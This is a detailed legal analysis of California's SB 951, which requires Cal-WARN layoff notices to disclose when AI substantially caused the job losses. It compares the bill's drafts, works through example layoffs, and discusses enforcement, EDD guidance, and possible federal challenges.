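SB 951 takes effect on January 1, 2027. It does not specify an effective date and has no urgency clause, which would have made it effective immediately. It therefore follows the state constitution's default rule, under which a law takes effect on the first January 1 after a 90-day waiting period. Counted from September 30, that period ends on December 29, 2026.

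The law has no special rule for layoffs already under way on January 1. The most natural reading is that a notice must follow the rules in force on the day the employer gives it. An employer planning layoffs for March 2, 2027, or later can wait until January to give 60 days' notice, but would then have to include the AI details. If it gave notice in December, it apparently would not have to include them, even for layoffs months away. So the first notices with the new heading will probably be for layoffs in March, unless some employers include the details early or give notice late.

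### Four versions compared

People looking up the law can easily find a description of the wrong version. GovBuddy's *SB 951*, a bill-tracking page last verified on October 2, 2026, has a summary of the 90-day bill above the signed text.

| Provision | February 2 | May 14 | July 2 | Signed September 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate act | Separate act | Part of Cal-WARN | Part of Cal-WARN |
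| Length of notice | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Private employers covered by the layoff notice | Any size | Any size | Sites with 75 or more people | Sites with 75 or more people |
| Layoffs that trigger notice | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce | 25 workers in 30 days | 50 employees in 30 days, or any closing or long-distance move | Same as July |
| AI or automation as the cause | In whole or in substantial part | In whole | In whole or in substantial part | In whole or in substantial part |
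| Contractors and public employees | Covered | Covered, except in many school districts | Not covered by the layoff notice | Not covered |
| Technology to identify | System and vendor | Type and vendor | Type and vendor | Type |
| Reason for using AI | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Right of first bid | Employers with more than 100 workers | Same, unless a union contract conflicts | None | None |
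| Ban on discharge after notice | Employers with more than 100 workers | All employers, except for cause | None | None |
| Notice about hiring | When AI reduces or ends hiring | When AI alone permanently ends hiring for a position | When AI is a substantial cause of permanently ending hiring | None, but EDD must report on hiring by 2028 |

The signed law went back to the bill's original wording on causation, but most of the other provisions became narrower. Two examples show how much difference this makes. In both, each worker earns $1,000 a week and has worked at the company for over a year, and all the layoffs happen on the same day.

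### Thirty automated jobs at a site of 90

A company has 90 employees, all at one site, and replaces 30 of them with AI.

Under the February bill, the lower threshold for this company was a quarter of its workforce, so 23 layoffs would have been enough. The 30 workers would have received 90 days' notice, but the company was too small for the right of first bid or the ban on discharge to apply.

If the company had given no notice, it would have owed each worker up to 60 days' back pay, or about $8,570. That comes to about $257,000 for all 30, before benefits. It could also have faced a fine of up to $500 a day, or $45,000 over the 90 days, unless it paid the workers within three weeks.

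Under the law as signed, the company doesn't have to give notice of the layoffs or tell anyone about the AI. Its site is large enough for Cal-WARN to apply, but 30 layoffs are too few to count as a mass layoff. The federal act doesn't apply either, because the company has fewer than 100 employees. The workers may not learn until their last day that they are losing their jobs.

The company would have to lay off 20 more people within 30 days, or substantially close the site, before it owed a notice.

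### Sixty layoffs at a site of 400

A larger company lays off 60 of the 400 people at one site. AI has taken over the work of 35 of them, and the other 25 lose their jobs because sales are down.

In February, two laws would have applied. The bill would have given the 35 workers 90 days' notice, a right of first bid on other jobs, and protection from discharge. Cal-WARN would have entitled all 60 to at least 60 days' notice. The company could have given everyone 90 days' notice or told the 35 a month before the others.

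If the employer had given no notice, all 60 workers could have claimed back pay under Cal-WARN, worth about $514,000. For 35 of them, the bill would have added a second claim, worth another $300,000. The bill did not bar workers from collecting both, although a court might have refused to compensate them twice for the same lost wages.

As signed, the law requires one notice, 60 days ahead, for all 60 workers. AI accounts for 35 of the layoffs, or 58 percent, and without them the company wouldn't have owed a notice, so it would be hard to argue that AI wasn't a substantial cause. The company must count those 35 in the notice and describe the work that AI will take over. The other 25 workers apparently get the same notice, with "technology displacement" at the top, although AI had nothing to do with their layoffs.

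If the company gives no notice, it owes the same $514,000 in back pay, plus a fine of up to $30,000 if it doesn't pay the workers within three weeks. SB 951 did not change these amounts. The law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) correctly describes the thresholds, notice period and penalty provisions as unchanged.

One problem with EDD's future totals is that they will partly depend on how many layoffs employers make for unrelated reasons. A company that automates 49 jobs and makes no other cuts reports nothing, while a company that automates 35 jobs and cuts 25 others in the same month reports 35.

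### A timely notice without the AI details

If the larger company gave all 60 workers and the required officials their notice on time but left out everything about AI, it would be breaking the law. It isn't clear what it would owe.

An employer owes back pay if it fails to give the notice required by subdivision (a) of section 1401, and the daily fine applies to the same failure, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1403*. The requirement to include the AI details is in subdivision (d). Read literally, the law therefore doesn't make a company pay its workers anything if it gives the notice required by subdivision (a) but omits the AI details.

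The bill's history supports this reading. In July and August, the bill still included a separate hiring notice and would have amended section 1403 to extend the fine to that notice. It never added the AI details to section 1403, though the drafters evidently knew how to attach the fine to a new duty.

Workers could reasonably reply that if the contents of a notice didn't matter, an employer could send one sentence announcing a layoff and leave out the dates and job titles that make it useful. They could also cite the staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, who wrote that an employer would face Cal-WARN's existing enforcement if it failed to provide "the additional Cal/WARN notice". The staff listed the $500 fine and warned that the courts might have to hear more cases. But the staff described the AI details as a separate notice, when they are a few lines in one that the employer already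 has to send. Courts also tend to rely on committee analyses mainly when a law's text is unclear.

The same question arises with the items that SB 617 added to the notices in 2025, which are also outside subdivision (a). *California Expands WARN Requirements*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, warned employers that they could be liable for 60 days' back pay if they didn't provide a "compliant" notice. This is sensible advice for cautious employers, but it doesn't have the authority of a court ruling.

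Two federal rules bear on incomplete notices, but neither settles what happens when an employer gives the full 60 days' notice and deliberately leaves out a required item. In *Childress v. Darby Lumber* (2004), the federal appeals court that covers California did not let an employer use the federal act's exceptions for short notice, because the employer hadn't explained in its notice why it was short. The omission mattered only because the notice was already late. Federal regulations excuse minor, inadvertent errors in a notice.

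Courts seem unlikely to award back pay just because a notice omits the AI details. If a court treated the notice as void, all 60 workers would collect two months' pay on top of the two months' warning they had already received, including the 25 whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI. A judge would probably want clearer wording in the law before ordering a company to pay $514,000 for that omission. But no California ruling appears to settle the point, and adding four items to a notice costs much less than a lawsuit.

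The Labor Commissioner has clearer authority to act, because the power to enforce "the notice requirements in Section 1401" (as reproduced by FindLaw) now extends to subdivision (d). Ordering a corrected notice before the layoffs take place would be the most useful step. How large a fine the commissioner could impose is less clear, since the $500 daily fine is tied to subdivision (a).

Employees might also try to sue under PAGA. All of these routes require proof that AI was a substantial cause. That would be easy if the chief executive had publicly attributed the layoffs to AI, as Jack Dorsey did at Block. Otherwise, the commissioner would have to determine the cause from budgets, internal plans and staffing records. In June, the bill lost its procedure for outsiders to report an employer to the commissioner, and the signed law has no special procedure for complaints about AI.

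### The "category or type" objection

In August, the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill didn't explain how to sort AI tools into categories or types. The coalition's example was a platform that drafts documents and does administrative work that support staff used to do. An employer could accurately identify the platform by its product name, as "generative AI", or as "productivity automation software", and the coalition argued that employers couldn't know which one the law required.

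It warned that the Labor Commissioner might find a broad description of the tool too vague, while naming the product could breach a confidentiality agreement with the vendor. Two employers might also describe the same tool differently, which would make EDD's data less useful.

The Assembly mostly resolved the confidentiality problem on August 21, when it removed the requirement to name the vendor. An employer shouldn't need to disclose a product name either, because it isn't a category or a type in the ordinary sense of those words. An employer has to describe only the technology that "substantially resulted in" the displacement, which will usually be one or two systems, so the coalition also exaggerated the burden when it warned that employers would have to classify payroll, scheduling and job-application software.

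The worry about vagueness is more reasonable. The law requires the "specific" category, which suggests that "AI" alone isn't enough, but it doesn't define how much detail an employer should give. "Generative AI for drafting legal documents" would probably comply, but "software" probably wouldn't.

The coalition was also right about the data. Employers send their notices to EDD as Word or PDF attachments, so each company will write its description in its own words. Three companies might report the same product as a "virtual agent", a "chatbot" and "customer experience automation". EDD staff would have to read the notices and sort the descriptions themselves.

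A form with a short list of categories would solve most of this. EDD could list customer service chatbots, document drafting, programming tools, robots and self-checkout machines, and leave room for other answers. The June 22 text would have let EDD and the Labor Commissioner write regulations for the new duties, but Reyes's July amendments removed that power along with the separate act. EDD can still publish a sample form, although employers might not have to use it.

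The notices should be informative even without standard categories, because employers must also list the job functions that the technology will take over. Functions such as "answering billing questions" and "scheduling repair visits" describe the change better than the type of AI does, and an employer is more likely to be certain of them.

### EDD's guidance so far

EDD's guide for employers had no information about SB 951 as of November 28, 2026, about a month before the law takes effect. Its "New for 2026" section covered only SB 617. Its checklist of what a notice must contain included the job titles, the dates and the CalFresh phone number, but none of the AI details, so an employer that relied on it in January would leave them out.

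The Employment Development Department (EDD) may still update the guide in time. It published an information notice about the previous changes under SB 617, *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, and could do the same for SB 951. That notice mostly listed the new requirements, which was enough because employers only had to add contact details and some standard text. For SB 951, employers also need to know what "substantial part" means and how to count layoffs with several causes, so examples would help more than a list. But EDD doesn't enforce the law, so the Labor Commissioner or a court could disagree with its advice.

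### Reactions to the signing

Newsom signed SB 951 as part of a package of AI bills. Besides SB 947, the package included limits on AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions and a ban on most technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) quotes Newsom as saying that "AI should expand opportunity" and not "come at the expense of workers and families".

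The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which had sponsored SB 951, declared victory. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, was a little more measured, saying that four of the bills together showed the country "how we can begin to put guardrails on AI at work", according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a news item based on the governor's announcement. SB 951 can fairly be called a beginning, because the signed law lacked much of what the federation had originally proposed.

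Newsom's office and Gonzalez both called the laws "first-in-the-nation". That is true of SB 951 only in a narrow sense, because New York and Connecticut had acted earlier. Unlike those states, California requires employers to list the job functions that AI will take over.

The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed both SB 951 and SB 947, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua. These objections applied more to earlier versions of SB 951. An employer now has to add four items to a document it was already writing, and the law creates no new fine. The remaining cost is mostly legal advice on whether AI was a substantial cause, which could be significant for a company whose layoffs have several causes.

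### Federal action against state AI laws

SB 951 could face a challenge from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considers too burdensome, including any that might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies that develop or deploy AI to disclose information. An employer that replaces staff with AI could count as deploying it, which would make SB 951 the kind of law the order describes.

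The order can't cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that SB 951 conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The most relevant statute, the federal WARN Act, is little help to a challenger because its protections add to workers' rights under other laws.

A First Amendment challenge is more plausible but still looks weak. Governments can generally require businesses to disclose plain facts, and employers have had to list dates and job titles in layoff notices since the federal act took effect. The cause of a layoff is more open to dispute, so an employer could argue that the state is making it endorse a contested explanation under a heading the state wrote. But the employer makes the first judgment about whether AI was a substantial cause, and it can add its own account of the other causes.

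Congress has more power than the president to block state laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a version of it from the budget bill. Whether a similar ban would cover SB 951 would depend on the ban's wording. A ban on "regulating" AI systems might not cover it, because SB 951 doesn't restrict how anyone builds or uses AI. If a ban did cover it, employers would probably still have to give ordinary Cal-WARN notices, because the AI details are in a separate subdivision.

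Layoff reporting also seems an unlikely first target, because it has some Republican support. Senator Hawley's federal bill would require similar reports nationwide.
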